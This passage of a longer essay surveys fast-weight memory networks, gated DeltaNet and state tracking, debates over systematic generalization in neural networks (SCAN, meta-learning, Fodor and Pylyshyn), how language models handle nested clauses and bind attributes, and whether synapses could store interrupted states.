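They also trained networks to predict the next word in Wikipedia articles, without resetting the memory between sections of text. The table gives perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the network is choosing among, so lower is better. Transformer-XL is a transformer that keeps only a limited number of recent states.

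| Network | Temporary numbers stored | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Fast weights, additive rule | 0.13 million | over 260 |
| Fast weights, delta rule | 0.13 million | 29.4 |
| Transformer-XL | 0.13 million | 65.5 |
| Transformer-XL | 1.05 million | 30.1 |
| Transformer-XL | 6.29 million | 25.5 |

With the same amount of temporary memory, fast weights performed far better than copies. The transformer, which stores copies, needed about eight times as much memory to come close, and did better when it had more. Copying therefore has an advantage when memory is plentiful, as it is in a computer.

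### Fast Weight Memory

*Learning Associative Inference Using Fast Weight Memory*, by Imanol Schlag, Tsendsuren Munkhdalai and Schmidhuber, had used a similar correction rule in 2020. Their slow network was an LSTM, and it wrote each value under a pair of keys instead of one. One key might stand for a person and the other for an action. The network multiplied the two keys, much as in Smolensky's tensor products, so that every combination had its own address.

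Multiplying the keys reduces interference. Ten symbols form 100 ordered pairs. Placing the two keys side by side would give only 20 components, and two pairs with one symbol in common would have a scalar product of 0.5 when scaled to length one. Multiplication gives 100 components, enough to make all the pairs orthogonal. It also builds the address for a new combination from familiar parts, as systematicity requires.

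The network can chain associations by using each retrieved value as one of the two keys in the next query. In one story, it had read that Gertrude is a mouse and that mice are afraid of wolves. Asked what Gertrude is afraid of, it made three queries:

1. The first used keys from the LSTM and best matched the recent words "gertrude" and "afraid".
2. The second combined the result with another key and matched "gertrude is a mouse".
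3. The third matched "mice are afraid of wolves", and the network answered "wolf".

The stories came from bAbI, a collection of 20 types of simple question-answering tasks set in a small simulated world. Schlag and his co-authors joined the stories into one continuous sequence, so the network also had to discard facts from earlier stories. They trained each network to predict either only the answers or every word, and measured how many questions it answered correctly.

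| Network | Trained on answers | Trained on every word | Slow weights | Temporary numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Weight Memory | 96.75% | 93.04% | 0.69 million | 33,300 |
| Metalearned Neural Memory | 88.97% | 69.30% | 1.1 million | 30,500 |
| Transformer-XL | 87.66% | 90.23% | 10.5 million | 4.3 million |
| LSTM | 80.88% | 80.15% | 8 million | 4,096 |
| 2016 fast weights | 13.22% | 0% | 0.55 million | 263,000 |

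Metalearned Neural Memory also combines an LSTM with fast weights, but its memory is a network with several layers. The 2016 design did worst, although it had about eight times as many temporary numbers as Fast Weight Memory. *Learning Associative Inference* suggests that the 2016 design did worst because it could not remove old associations and its memory decayed at a fixed rate. This explanation is plausible, but the result came from a reimplementation that never trained successfully, so it is weak evidence of how well the design could do.

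Chaining mattered less to the overall score than the Gertrude example suggests. A version that made only one query still got more than 95% right, and the extra queries helped mainly on rarer, harder tasks. Placing the keys side by side instead of multiplying them lowered accuracy by about five percentage points. The test stories came from the same simulated world as the training stories, so a high score does not show that the network could handle names or relations in entirely new roles.

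A second experiment tested generalization more directly. The network had to find its way to a reward on small maps with five locations and three possible actions. It trained on 600 random maps and had to explore 600 new ones. Fast Weight Memory, with 14,000 slow weights, learned faster than the LSTMs and did better on the new maps. The largest LSTM had 67.4 million weights and did well on the training maps, but largely by memorizing them.

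These results are good evidence that a network can learn to bind items temporarily and combine the bindings. They do not test recursion, because the network never had to interrupt one story to process another and then return to the first. The number of weights in the memory also grows with the cube of the vector length, so vectors of 32 components need 32,768 weights and vectors of 1,000 components would need a billion.

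### Gated fast weights in language models

Later models kept the delta rule but returned to a single key. *Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) added recurrent connections to these models, which can improve results but prevent the network from training on all the words of a text in parallel. In 2024, Songlin Yang and colleagues found a parallel training method for the delta rule without these connections, which made it practical for large language models.

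Gated DeltaNet adds a decay factor α that the network computes afresh for each word:

F(t) = α F(t−1) [I − β k(t) k(t)ᵀ] + β v(t) k(t)ᵀ.

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged. If α is 1, this is the delta rule with its terms rearranged. Hinton's scheme had to use one compromise decay rate, but a gated network could learn to keep α near 1 until the sentence ends and then reduce it to clear the memory.

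Merrill and colleagues report that several recent language models use layers of this type, including Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear from 2025 and Qwen 3.5 from 2026. They built Olmo Hybrid by replacing three-quarters of the attention layers in Olmo 3, a transformer with about seven billion weights, with such layers. Olmo Hybrid reached the same score as Olmo 3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens. On a test of finding and using information in texts of 64,000 tokens, Olmo Hybrid scored 76.9 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9 when both used the same method of adapting to long texts. With a different method, Olmo Hybrid scored 85.0.

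So fast weights now work in large language models as well as in toy networks. But all of these models are hybrids, and their remaining attention layers still store a key and a value for every token. Irie and Gershman report that transformers remain much better than fast weights at precise retrieval, which is one reason to combine the two. A hybrid that returned correctly to an outer clause might therefore be using those stored keys and values rather than its fast weights.

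### Flips, swaps and changing states

Returning to an outer clause requires the right operations as well as enough memory. A simple test is parity, the task of deciding whether a sequence of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. To solve it, a network has to change its state at every 1 and keep the same state at every 0.

The delta rule multiplies the value stored under the key by 1 − β. If β can be as large as 2, this factor can be −1. The network can then store the number 1 and reverse its sign at each 1 in the input, so a negative number means the input so far has contained an odd number of 1s. If β can't exceed 1, the factor is never negative. A long run of 1s can then shrink the stored number or move it toward a fixed value, but can't keep it alternating between two values.

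*Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) summarizes a proof by Riccardo Grazzi and colleagues that linear recurrent networks restricted to positive factors can't solve parity. According to *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (2025), standard DeltaNet fails for this reason. Olmo Hybrid allows negative factors, but the Qwen and Kimi models don't.

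The larger range also lets the network swap the fillers of two roles. Suppose the fast weights hold John under the agent key (1, 0) and the girl under the patient key (0, 1). If the network applies the delta rule with the key (0.707, −0.707), a value of zero and β = 2, it multiplies the memory by the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), which makes John the patient and the girl the agent. Like the matrix that reverses sentences in Smolensky's scheme, the swap works for any two fillers. With β = 1, the same step would leave an equal mixture of John and the girl in both roles.

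Shuffling more items takes several swaps. Tracking the order of five objects through any sequence of rearrangements is a standard hard case. *M²RNN* (2026) reports that a network can track any number of objects, n, if it can apply up to n − 1 swaps at each step, so five objects take up to four swaps per step.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts such tasks by how the state changes. The table shows which kinds each architecture can provably handle for sequences of any length when its numbers have limited precision. For the transformer, the precision limit does not apply to the sums over past words.

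| Change of state | Example | Gated DeltaNet, β up to 1 | Gated DeltaNet, β up to 2 | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set once | x is 4 | all | all | all |
| Replace with a new value | x was 4 and is now 2 | all | all | some |
| Update from the old value | add 5 to x | some | all | none |
| Any rearrangement | swap x and y | not established | all | none |

The paper also points out that Grazzi's proof about parity assumes exact multiplication. Computers round numbers, and the right kind of rounding lets even a network with positive factors solve parity. In practice, models with recurrent layers trained directly on the first three kinds of task still worked on much longer sequences, but had only limited success with arbitrary rearrangements.

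Howe (2026), in *The Automaton Underneath*, found that related networks could fit 32-step sequences perfectly but fail on longer ones, even on parity. Their median accuracy at tracking rearrangements of five objects was 0.20 at step 512. Howe traced the failure to the term that adds new information to the memory. Without this term, the input could only transform what the memory already held, and median accuracy rose to 1.00. The results on parity suggest that success depends heavily on the details of the network and its training.

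Howe's remedy of removing the additive term would not suit a network that reads sentences, because the network could then rearrange existing bindings but could not store Bill when he is first mentioned. The network has to learn both to write new bindings and to transform old ones, and Howe's results suggest that learning one can interfere with the other.

### How deeply a fixed memory can nest

Matching nested brackets is a simplified version of returning to outer clauses. Each opening bracket interrupts what came before, and each closing bracket has to match the most recent opening bracket still open. If the nesting depth has a fixed limit, the task belongs to the second row of the table, so Gated DeltaNet can solve it for any chosen limit, even with β no larger than 1. The network in the proof has one layer for each of its simple components, so a higher limit may require more layers.

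No memory of fixed size and precision can handle unlimited nesting depth. With round and square brackets, there are 2ᴰ sequences of D opening brackets. A memory of B bits can be in only 2ᴮ states, so if D is greater than B, at least two of the sequences must lead to the same state. The network responds to both identically, although they need different closing brackets.

This limit is very high. A layer of Olmo Hybrid stores about 550,000 numbers of 16 bits each, or almost nine million bits. Saving a full vector at each depth takes more room than saving one bracket, and each of the layer's 30 fast-weight matrices can keep at most 96 arbitrary vectors without interference, because its keys have 96 components. People rarely go beyond three levels of centre-embedding even in writing, so the fixed size of fast weights does not prevent them from modelling human sentences.

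It does matter for Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument from productivity, which requires a memory that can expand without changing what the system knows. A larger matrix of fast weights needs longer keys or values, and the slow network needs new weights to produce them. A transformer can lengthen its list without changing any weights, so it is more like a Turing machine given extra tape. But extra tape helps only if the machine's rules can use it, and the table shows that a growing list does not by itself let a transformer track every kind of change.

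Networks with fast weights are likely to be limited by what they have learned well before they run out of capacity. A network trained only on sentences with one interruption might have room for dozens more saved states but still fail at a second interruption because it never learned to give the two outer clauses different keys.

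## Systematic generalization and embedded clauses in trained transformers

### The SCAN commands

A learner who knows what "run", "run twice" and "jump" mean should also know what "jump twice" means. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested whether recurrent networks can make this inference. They created SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands, each paired with one sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means turn left twice, jump once and walk three times.

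Researchers trained 180 network designs on part of a set of commands and tested them on the rest. The results depended on which commands were held back.

| Commands in the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Compound commands with "turn left", after training on "turn left" alone | 90.3% |
| Commands that need 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
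| Compound commands with "jump", after training on "jump" alone | 1.2% |

The random test only required the networks to recombine pieces that appeared in many training commands. In the "jump" test, "jump" had appeared in training only by itself, and the networks didn't treat it as the same kind of word as "run". One network's vector for "run" had a similarity of 0.73 to its vector for "look", on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The vector nearest to "jump" had a similarity of only 0.15 to it, so what the network learned about "run" and "look" did not carry over to "jump". "Turn left" was easier because the left-turn action also occurs in commands such as "walk left".

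Adding compound "jump" commands to the training set helped. With eight, the best network got 38.3% of the others right, and with 32 it got 88.4%. But even a network that did well could make strange mistakes. One could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

These results are old and apply to recurrent networks. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that convolutional networks generalized better, although their errors were still unsystematic. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) describes a recurrent design that also improved substantially on earlier ones. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) questions the test itself, arguing that SCAN does not necessarily measure strong generalization.

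An ordinary transformer had the same trouble as the recurrent networks. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, found that it got 99.27% of the compound "jump" commands wrong. The error rate fell to 0.22% when they swapped the meanings of words from one training episode to the next and gave the network examples that showed the current meanings. Because the meaning of "jump" kept changing, the network could not store a fixed meaning in its slow weights. It had to take the meaning from the examples and use the weights for more general knowledge about how commands work. The new training did not help with longer sequences, where the error rate was 100%.

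### Inventing a language for people and networks

Lake and Baroni's main experiment in 2023 compared a network with people, using invented words that stood for coloured circles. The words varied between participants, but in one version "dax" meant red, "wif" green and "lug" blue. Three other words worked like functions:

- "Fep" repeats the colour before it three times, so "dax fep" is red, red, red.
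- "Blicket" puts the colour before it on both sides of the colour after it, so "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green.
- "Kiki" reverses the order of the phrases on either side of it, so "dax kiki lug" is blue, red.

"Wif blicket dax kiki lug" therefore means blue, green, red, green. A fourth colour word, "zup", appeared in the examples only by itself, like "jump" in SCAN.

Twenty-five people studied 14 examples and then translated ten new phrases. They gave exactly the right sequence 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when the answer was longer than any in the examples. About a quarter of their errors came from translating each word as one circle, as if "fep" were the name of a colour.

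The network was a small transformer with about 1.4 million weights. Lake and Baroni trained it on 100,000 episodes, each with its own invented grammar, some examples and some new phrases to translate. They call this method meta-learning for compositionality, where meta-learning means learning how to learn. The weights stayed fixed during the test, so the network had to infer each new grammar from the examples in its input.

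The best network translated every phrase correctly when it gave its most probable answer. When Lake and Baroni instead sampled answers according to the network's probabilities, it was right 82.4% of the time, very close to the human figure. But during training they had deliberately paired some phrases with typical human mistakes, about as often as people made them. A network that learned these proportions would score near 80%, so the perfect score is better evidence of systematic behaviour than the match with people.

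### Does the training supply the systematicity?

The obvious objection is that the network had been trained on almost exactly this task 100,000 times. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) found that the grammars in 179 of the 200 validation episodes used combinations of functions that had already occurred in training, if one ignores which word has which meaning. The network might therefore have memorized these combinations and used the examples only to match words to functions.

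The network also did badly in some episodes when it was given the same phrases ten times each. In the worst, it was right 41% of the time and often confused the word for "twice" with the word for "thrice". The only example of "twice" in that episode also contained "thrice" and produced six circles. Someone who already knew "thrice" from the other examples could work out that the remaining word meant "twice".

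Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, tested a version of the network that Lake and Baroni had reported as perfectly systematic. They kept the original examples, generated 100 new phrases and tested each with every assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51 of the phrases, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25.

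One failure closely resembles Fodor and Pylyshyn's idea of a mind with gaps. The network could translate "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep", but with "dax" as the first word it was right in only 46% of the assignments, or 70% if another defensible reading is counted. Accuracy also depended on the colour assigned to "zup", which should make no difference, and ranged from 62% for green to 16% for yellow. Presenting the examples in random order reduced these problems but did not remove them.

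The network also failed when the rules changed. In training, every function had produced between two and eight circles. The network could not learn a word that repeated a colour nine times, or one that repeated it once, which only requires leaving the colour unchanged. It failed even when the answer was among the examples and only had to be copied. Nine may be an unfair test, since the network had never produced so long an answer. But Goodale and Mascarenhas also trained a new network without any functions of length four, and it could not reliably learn one, although it had practised with shorter and longer functions.

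They did not test people on these new problems. They expect people would have no difficulty with the missing four, which seems likely, but the original participants also made mistakes on about a fifth of the phrases.

Lake and Baroni reply that people practise too. Children are not born able to combine functions as adults do, and they get better at learning words as they grow. Mathematics, logic and programming take years of education. An adult therefore already has a great deal of relevant experience before the experiment, and it would be unfair to expect a network to succeed without any.

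This is a good reply to the complaint that the network needed training at all, but it doesn't address how sensitive the network was to the details of its training. When Goodale and Mascarenhas made functions of every length from two to eight equally common, the network struggled to generalize at all. Children with different experiences all learn to combine words, so a theory of how they do it should not fail after such a small change in training. Lake and Baroni also accept that their procedure is not a realistic model of childhood and works only when a new episode resembles those in training. On COGS, a test of translating English sentences into logical formulas, their network made errors on 0.87% of items with new words or word combinations, but on 100% of items with any of three new types of sentence structure.

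### Agreement across a nested clause

Nested agreement tests whether a network can leave a clause and return to it, which the invented language does not test. In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", the network has to store the fact that "keys" is plural until it reaches "are", while matching the singular verb "holds" to "man".

*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) compared people with a recurrent network on sentences with nested dependencies. Researchers had already found that a recurrent language model used a very small group of units to track whether a noun was singular or plural over a long distance. When one clause ended before the next began, this mechanism reset in time for the second clause. When one clause interrupted the other, the network made more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one. People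 also made more errors on the inner verb, but they stayed above chance and the network did not, according to the account of this work in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021).

This is close to a direct observation of the recursion problem, since both clauses needed the same few units. Hinton worried that the inner clause would erase the outer one, but here the units stayed occupied by the outer clause and the network got the inner clause wrong.

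Lakretz and colleagues then tested four sizes of GPT-2, a transformer from 2019. The largest made almost no errors on sentences like "The keys that the man holds are red". Adding a three-word phrase after the inner subject made all four do worse than chance on the inner verb in one type of sentence, where the inner subject was singular and the nouns on either side of it were plural. In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red", they tended to prefer "hold" to "holds". All four stayed above chance on the outer verb. GPT-2 probably gave too much weight to the wrong nouns. It had not lost "man", because a transformer keeps a separate record of every word.

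The comparison with people was also uneven. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) points out that the human participants had received substantial training, with examples, instructions and feedback, while GPT-2 had received none. According to *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026), Lampinen made the comparison fairer in 2024 by putting example sentences in the prompt for two versions of Chinchilla, another language model. Two examples gave the models less information than the participants had received, but the version with seven billion weights still did at least as well as people, and better on some of the more complex sentences. The version with 70 billion did better than people on almost all the nested sentences. Both versions improved with eight examples.

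So the failure that Lakretz and colleagues found in 2021 did not reflect a general limit of transformers. People may also need some practice before they do well on the hardest sentences.

### Who did what, six clauses deep

A model can choose correctly between "holds" and "hold" without knowing who holds what. In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025) tested whether models know who did what by asking questions about sentences with one to six nested clauses. Half of the sentences described likely events, such as a dog chasing a cat. The other half had the same structure but described unlikely events, as in "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail". A model that follows the structure should do equally well on both, while one that guesses from general knowledge should do worse on the unlikely sentences.

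They tested three language models with and without reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The table gives the accuracy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2025, on the simplest questions, such as "What did the waiter do?" and "Who seated the waiter?"

| Nested clauses | Likely, no reasoning | Unlikely, no reasoning | Likely, with reasoning | Unlikely, with reasoning |
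|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2% | 95.4% | 100% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 88.4% | 81.8% | 99.5% | 93.4% |
| 4 | 87.0% | 53.0% | 97.4% | 93.4% |
| 6 | 80.9% | 43.0% | 94.6% | 91.9% |

Without reasoning, the model relied more and more on what was likely as clauses were nested more deeply. With reasoning, it could usually identify who did what to whom even in an unlikely sentence with six nested clauses, far more than people attempt in speech or writing.

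Claude scored much lower on questions about chains of causes, with about 60% correct for the most deeply nested sentences even with reasoning. Madhusudan and colleagues take this as evidence of a basic limit on structural processing. But without reasoning, Claude also got fewer than half of these questions right for sentences about likely events with a single nested clause, although it almost always correctly identified who had done what in them. Some of the questions are also odd. For "The dog that the mailman startled barked", one question asks about the consequence of the dog's involvement, and the expected answer is that there was none. The low scores may therefore be due as much to the questions as to the nesting.

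Madhusudan and colleagues also ran a small pilot study with 24 people. On the likely sentences, participants' accuracy was 83% with one nested clause, 67% with two, 39% with three and 72% with four. With three nested clauses, they did better on the unlikely sentences than on the likely ones. The researchers suggest that people may pay closer attention to grammar when they can't rely on meaning. However, each percentage comes from only three people, who each answered six questions about one sentence, so both the better performance on unlikely sentences and the recovery at four clauses could easily be due to chance.

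Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that pencil and paper help people use more of the grammar they know. Written reasoning gives a language model something very similar. By the same argument, Claude's errors without reasoning come at least partly from the limits of a single pass through the network, rather than from not knowing how clauses nest.

A language model that handles six nested clauses is still a poor model of a human listener. Oh and Linzen, cited by Lappin, attribute the models' advantage to perfect access to large amounts of earlier text. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) objects that language models do not explain well why people find each further level of embedding harder. The table weakens this objection a little, because Claude without reasoning also got worse with depth. But Claude's accuracy fell most where general knowledge could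 not help, and people may not fail for the same reason.

Other evidence suggests that language models do represent the structure of sentences. The Language Log post *LLMs and tree-structuring* quotes the summary of a 2025 experiment in which 372 people and several language models had to infer from one example which words to delete from a new sentence. Both the people and the models tended to delete whole phrases. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) found that centre-embedded sentences in the training data lead a model to prefer rules based on sentence structure. In right-branching sentences, a model can usually find a verb's subject by choosing a nearby noun. Centre-embedding makes that shortcut unreliable, so centre-embedded sentences may be the most useful to learn from even though they are the hardest to process.

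### How language models bind

Language models face a direct counterpart of von der Malsburg's problem of the red square and the green circle. If a text mentions a green square and a blue circle, the model has to record which colour goes with which shape. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models attach the same vector, called a binding ID, to an item and its attribute. "Green" and "square" would share one binding ID, and "blue" and "circle" another. They confirmed this by changing the models' internal activity and observing the effects. Every sufficiently large model they examined from two families used binding IDs.

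The method resembles Smolensky's role vectors, but it can be simpler because the words remain separate. Suppose that the model adds a tag t₁ to the vectors for "green" and "square", and a tag t₂ to those for "blue" and "circle". As long as each word has its own vector, the model can find the colour of the square by looking for a colour with the same tag. If it added all four vectors into one, the total would be

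green + square + blue + circle + 2t₁ + 2t₂,

which is also the total for a blue square and a green circle. Smolensky had to multiply because he wanted the whole structure in one vector.

Feng and Steinhardt also found that the distance between two tags reflects how well the model can tell them apart. Tags that are too similar would therefore get mixed up, much like overlapping keys in an associative memory.

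*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) found that nine models, with 2 billion to 72 billion weights, retrieve bound items by combining three mechanisms rather than relying on a single set of tags. The positional mechanism uses the item's position in the text, which works well near the beginning and end but becomes unreliable in the middle. The lexical mechanism uses the word that the item is bound to, and the reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the item itself. This mixture should produce occasional errors that an exact symbolic memory would not make.

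Binding a colour to a shape is still a long way from following a rule. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, examined how Llama3-70B, a language model with openly available weights, learns abstract rules from examples. They concentrated on attention heads, the separate attention units that work side by side in each layer. Suppose the input is "dog cat dog, red blue red, seven nine", so that the next word should be "seven". The model finds it in three stages:

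1. In the early layers, some heads replace the words with abstract variables, according to how the words relate to one another. "Seven" becomes A and "nine" becomes B.
2. In the middle layers, other heads continue the pattern of variables, A B A, and predict another A.
3. In the later layers, a third set of heads retrieves the word that A currently stands for, "seven".

This is much closer to a Classical process than to simple association, because the middle stage would work the same way for any words. Yet nobody built the variables into the model. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) trained networks from scratch on a similar task to find out where they come from. Networks trained on a small vocabulary and few rules first solved the task using simple statistics, and developed symbolic mechanisms only after further training. Whether the mechanisms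 appeared depended on how diverse the data was and how training proceeded, not on any bias built into the architecture.

### One circuit or several

This leaves open whether a transformer uses the same weights for an embedded clause as for the sentence around it. The architecture partly allows this, because each layer applies the same weights at every word. A head that links "man" to "holds" in the inner clause could therefore also link "keys" to "are" in the outer one, and the network would need to learn agreement only once. A brain, though, would need many copies of the circuit, like the columns in Hinton's GLOM, to apply the same weights at many positions simultaneously.

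But different layers have different weights, which matters when the outer clause depends on the result of the inner one. To judge what Bill's annoyance was about, the model first has to work out that John disliked Mary. If it does this in the tenth layer, it can use the result only in the eleventh or later. Those layers would need their own copy of the knowledge of who feels what about whom, rather than reusing the tenth layer's, and the number of layers would limit how many clauses the model could nest in this way.

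A researcher could test whether the same heads link subjects to verbs in both outer and inner clauses by switching off the heads that do so in outer clauses. If the links in inner clauses also failed, the same heads would serve both. For the recurrent networks that Lakretz and colleagues describe, the evidence favours a single shared circuit, partly because the circuit failed when both clauses needed it. GPT-2 makes similar errors, but these do not show that it has a similar circuit, and Lakretz and colleagues noted that little was then known about its mechanisms.

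A model can reuse its layers by writing out its reasoning. Once it has written "John disliked Mary", those words go back into the first layer, and every layer can work on them again as part of the larger sentence. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) builds recursion into the design, so that a model can divide a task into subtasks and divide those in turn. It proves that a fixed depth of recursion gives no advantage over a model that works in a single context, while unlimited depth gives exponentially greater computational power. Such a system applies one set of weights at every level, as Hinton wanted, but it keeps the unfinished outer task as text or as a record of past words, so it depends on the copying that he wanted to avoid.

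### Does training explain systematicity?

*From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) presents Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument as a dilemma, in which networks either fail to behave as people do or merely implement a symbolic system. Researchers can test the first possibility, and the newer results count against it as a general claim about networks. Goodale and Mascarenhas nevertheless conclude that current networks with generic architectures do not produce systematic behaviour. Their experiments support this for a network with 1.4 million weights. For large language models, they cite GPT-4's score of 58% on Lake and Baroni's task, but GPT-4 dates from 2023, and its score is weak evidence about models three years later.

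Woydt and colleagues usefully suggest asking whether a training method reliably produces networks with systematic abilities. Such a method would contradict Fodor and Pylyshyn, but a single systematic network would not, because they never denied that someone could build one. Woydt and colleagues argue that no method has yet met this standard, and that a successful one would produce networks that consistently avoid unsystematic errors. They would excuse the errors of a network that learned the wrong rule but applied it everywhere, since it might have done well with the right assumption.

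People probably don't meet this last requirement themselves. More than half of the participants' errors in Lake and Baroni's experiment fit neither of the two patterns the study identified. Some may have followed a pattern the study missed, but others were probably slips. A standard for networks should allow for slips too, as Fodor and Pylyshyn did for people when they distinguished knowledge of a language from the ability to use it.

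Despite their paper's pessimistic title, Woydt and colleagues expect progress from networks that can check and correct the rules they have inferred, and they mention reasoning models as a step in this direction. They also consider whether systematic reasoning might emerge in larger models without special training, and cite the symbolic circuits that researchers have found.

Goodale and Mascarenhas make a deeper objection, which even perfect behaviour would not answer. Their example is much like Aizawa's four unstructured symbols. A mind that stored its sentences as a list could behave faultlessly, but the list would not explain why no mind has gaps. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) similarly distinguishes systematic behaviour from systematic representations, and takes Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim to be about representations. On this reading, Lake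 and Baroni answered a different question from the one Fodor and Pylyshyn raised, although they wrote that they had successfully addressed the challenge.

The work on mechanisms is a better answer because it concerns what happens inside the network. Yang and colleagues think it points towards a resolution of the whole debate. But Fodor and Pylyshyn could claim the evidence for their side, since a network that turns words into variables, applies a rule to them and turns them back into words looks like it implements a Classical machine. In a talk on language models and linguistics, Boleda (2026) argues that language is both regular and messy, and that language models combine symbolic and distributed approaches, which would avoid a choice between the two sides. The mixed methods of retrieval in *Mixing Mechanisms* fit this view better than either side's original position.

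For the dispute over explanation, the origin of the variables matters more than what the mechanism is called. Classical theorists hold that nobody understands "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John" because of the architecture that all minds share. The 2026 experiments suggest that a network can instead acquire the relevant structure from diverse experience. If so, there may be no such people because nobody grows up hearing so narrow a range of sentences. Chalmers asked for this kind of explanation in 1993. He wanted a property that makes networks systematic and evidence that they acquire it under reasonable conditions. The evidence is still incomplete, because language models learn from far more words than any child hears.

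The two explanations also make different predictions. If systematicity comes from diverse experience, learners with narrow experience should have gaps, as Goodale and Mascarenhas's retrained networks did. Young children would be a better test of this than adults, who already have years of practice at combining words. Lake and Baroni point to important changes between infancy and preschool in the ability to compose functions, which could come from learning. But if children could combine new words freely after very little exposure to language, diverse experience would be a much less convincing explanation.

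## Whether the brain could store an interrupted state in its synapses

However children learn to combine words, their brains must also remember Bill while they work out how John felt about Mary. Ba and colleagues favoured fast weights partly because real synapses change at many speeds, but some kinds of synaptic change can't do what the equations require. The equations use an outer product, which changes each connection according to the activity of both neurons it joins. To save an interrupted state, the change must also take effect within a word or so, outlast the inner clause, and fade before it disturbs later sentences.

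### Leftover calcium and used-up transmitter

Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. When a spike reaches a synapse, calcium flows into the sending neuron's terminal, which releases a chemical transmitter onto the receiving neuron. Calcium left over from one spike makes the next spike release more transmitter. This is called short-term facilitation. Each spike also uses up transmitter, so if spikes arrive faster than the terminal can replenish its supply, each has less effect than the last. This is called short-term depression.

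*The synaptic correlates of serial position effects in sequential working memory* sets out the standard model, which comes from Gianluigi Mongillo and colleagues:

du/dt = −u/τ_f + U₀(1 − u) r

dx/dt = (1 − x)/τ_d − u x r

Here r is the sending neuron's firing rate, u is the probability that it releases transmitter, and x is the fraction of its transmitter still available. U₀ sets how much each spike raises u, and τ_f and τ_d set how quickly facilitation and depression wear off. The connection's strength at any moment is proportional to u times x. The receiving neuron's activity doesn't appear in either equation.

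Suppose the neurons for Bill connect equally to those for "annoyed" and those for "disliked". After "Bill was annoyed", a Hebbian rule would strengthen only the connections to "annoyed", because those neurons were firing too, whereas facilitation strengthens both sets. By the end of the sentence, the neurons for Bill, John, "annoyed" and "disliked" have all fired and have leftover calcium, but no connection records that Bill was the one who was annoyed. This is the same problem as von der Malsburg's example of the red square and the green circle.

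The age of the traces might help. Facilitation fades in about a second, but a related effect called augmentation builds up slowly and lasts for tens of seconds, according to *Temporal Information* (2026), a commentary in the journal *eLife*. Mongillo and Misha Tsodyks proposed in 2025 that augmentation records the order and timing of remembered items. Bill and "annoyed" would then have older traces than John and "disliked". Their model is conceptual and does not rest on specific neural recordings, but *Temporal Information* notes that it can be tested, because it predicts that disrupting augmentation should impair memory for order and timing but spare memory for the items themselves. Even if this is right, augmentation would record the word order and not the interrupted state, so the listener would have to work out again from the remembered words what the outer clause had said so far.

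### One vector or a thousand

Synapses can store more if their changes depend on the receiving neuron as well as the sending one. Ba and colleagues based their upper limit on N² weights among N units, enough to store N activity vectors. Facilitation provides only one number per sending neuron, so N neurons can store N numbers, or a single vector.

*A Spiking Working Memory Model Based on Hebbian Short-Term Potentiation* (Fiebig and Lansner, 2017) provides a realistic size for comparison. Its simulated cortical model has 5,760 excitatory neurons, and each connects to any other with a probability of 0.2.

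| Kind of change | Depends on | Lasts | Numbers it can store in 5,760 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | sending neuron | about half a second in the model | 5,760 |
| Facilitation | sending neuron | about a second | 5,760 |
| Augmentation | sending neuron | tens of seconds | 5,760 |
| Fast Hebbian change | both neurons | minutes | 6.6 million |

The three changes that depend on the sender could not store three independent vectors, because the same spikes drive them all. Barak and Tsodyks (2007) note in *Persistent Activity in Neural Networks with Dynamic Synapses* that connections in the prefrontal cortex, the region most closely linked to working memory, also differ in how strongly they facilitate or depress. These differences could let one neuron keep several traces of its recent firing, each fading at its own rate, but the total stored would still grow with N, not N².

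The limit for Hebbian change is lower than Ba and colleagues' N² because most pairs of neurons have no connection. The 6.6 million connections could store at most 1,152 vectors of 5,760 numbers. If Hopfield's figure of 15% of the maximum still applies, the simplest rule would store about 170. The 2016 network uses each state as its own key, so the weight from one unit to another always equals the weight in the opposite direction. This also halves the number of independent weights, to about N²/2. These limits are not a problem for the proposal, since people rarely need to save more than three states.

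Facilitation would in effect keep a fading copy of the activity vector in the neurons' own terminals, without extra units. A single stored vector might seem enough, because people cope easily with one interruption but not with more. But the inner clause uses the same neurons, and their firing changes the copy.

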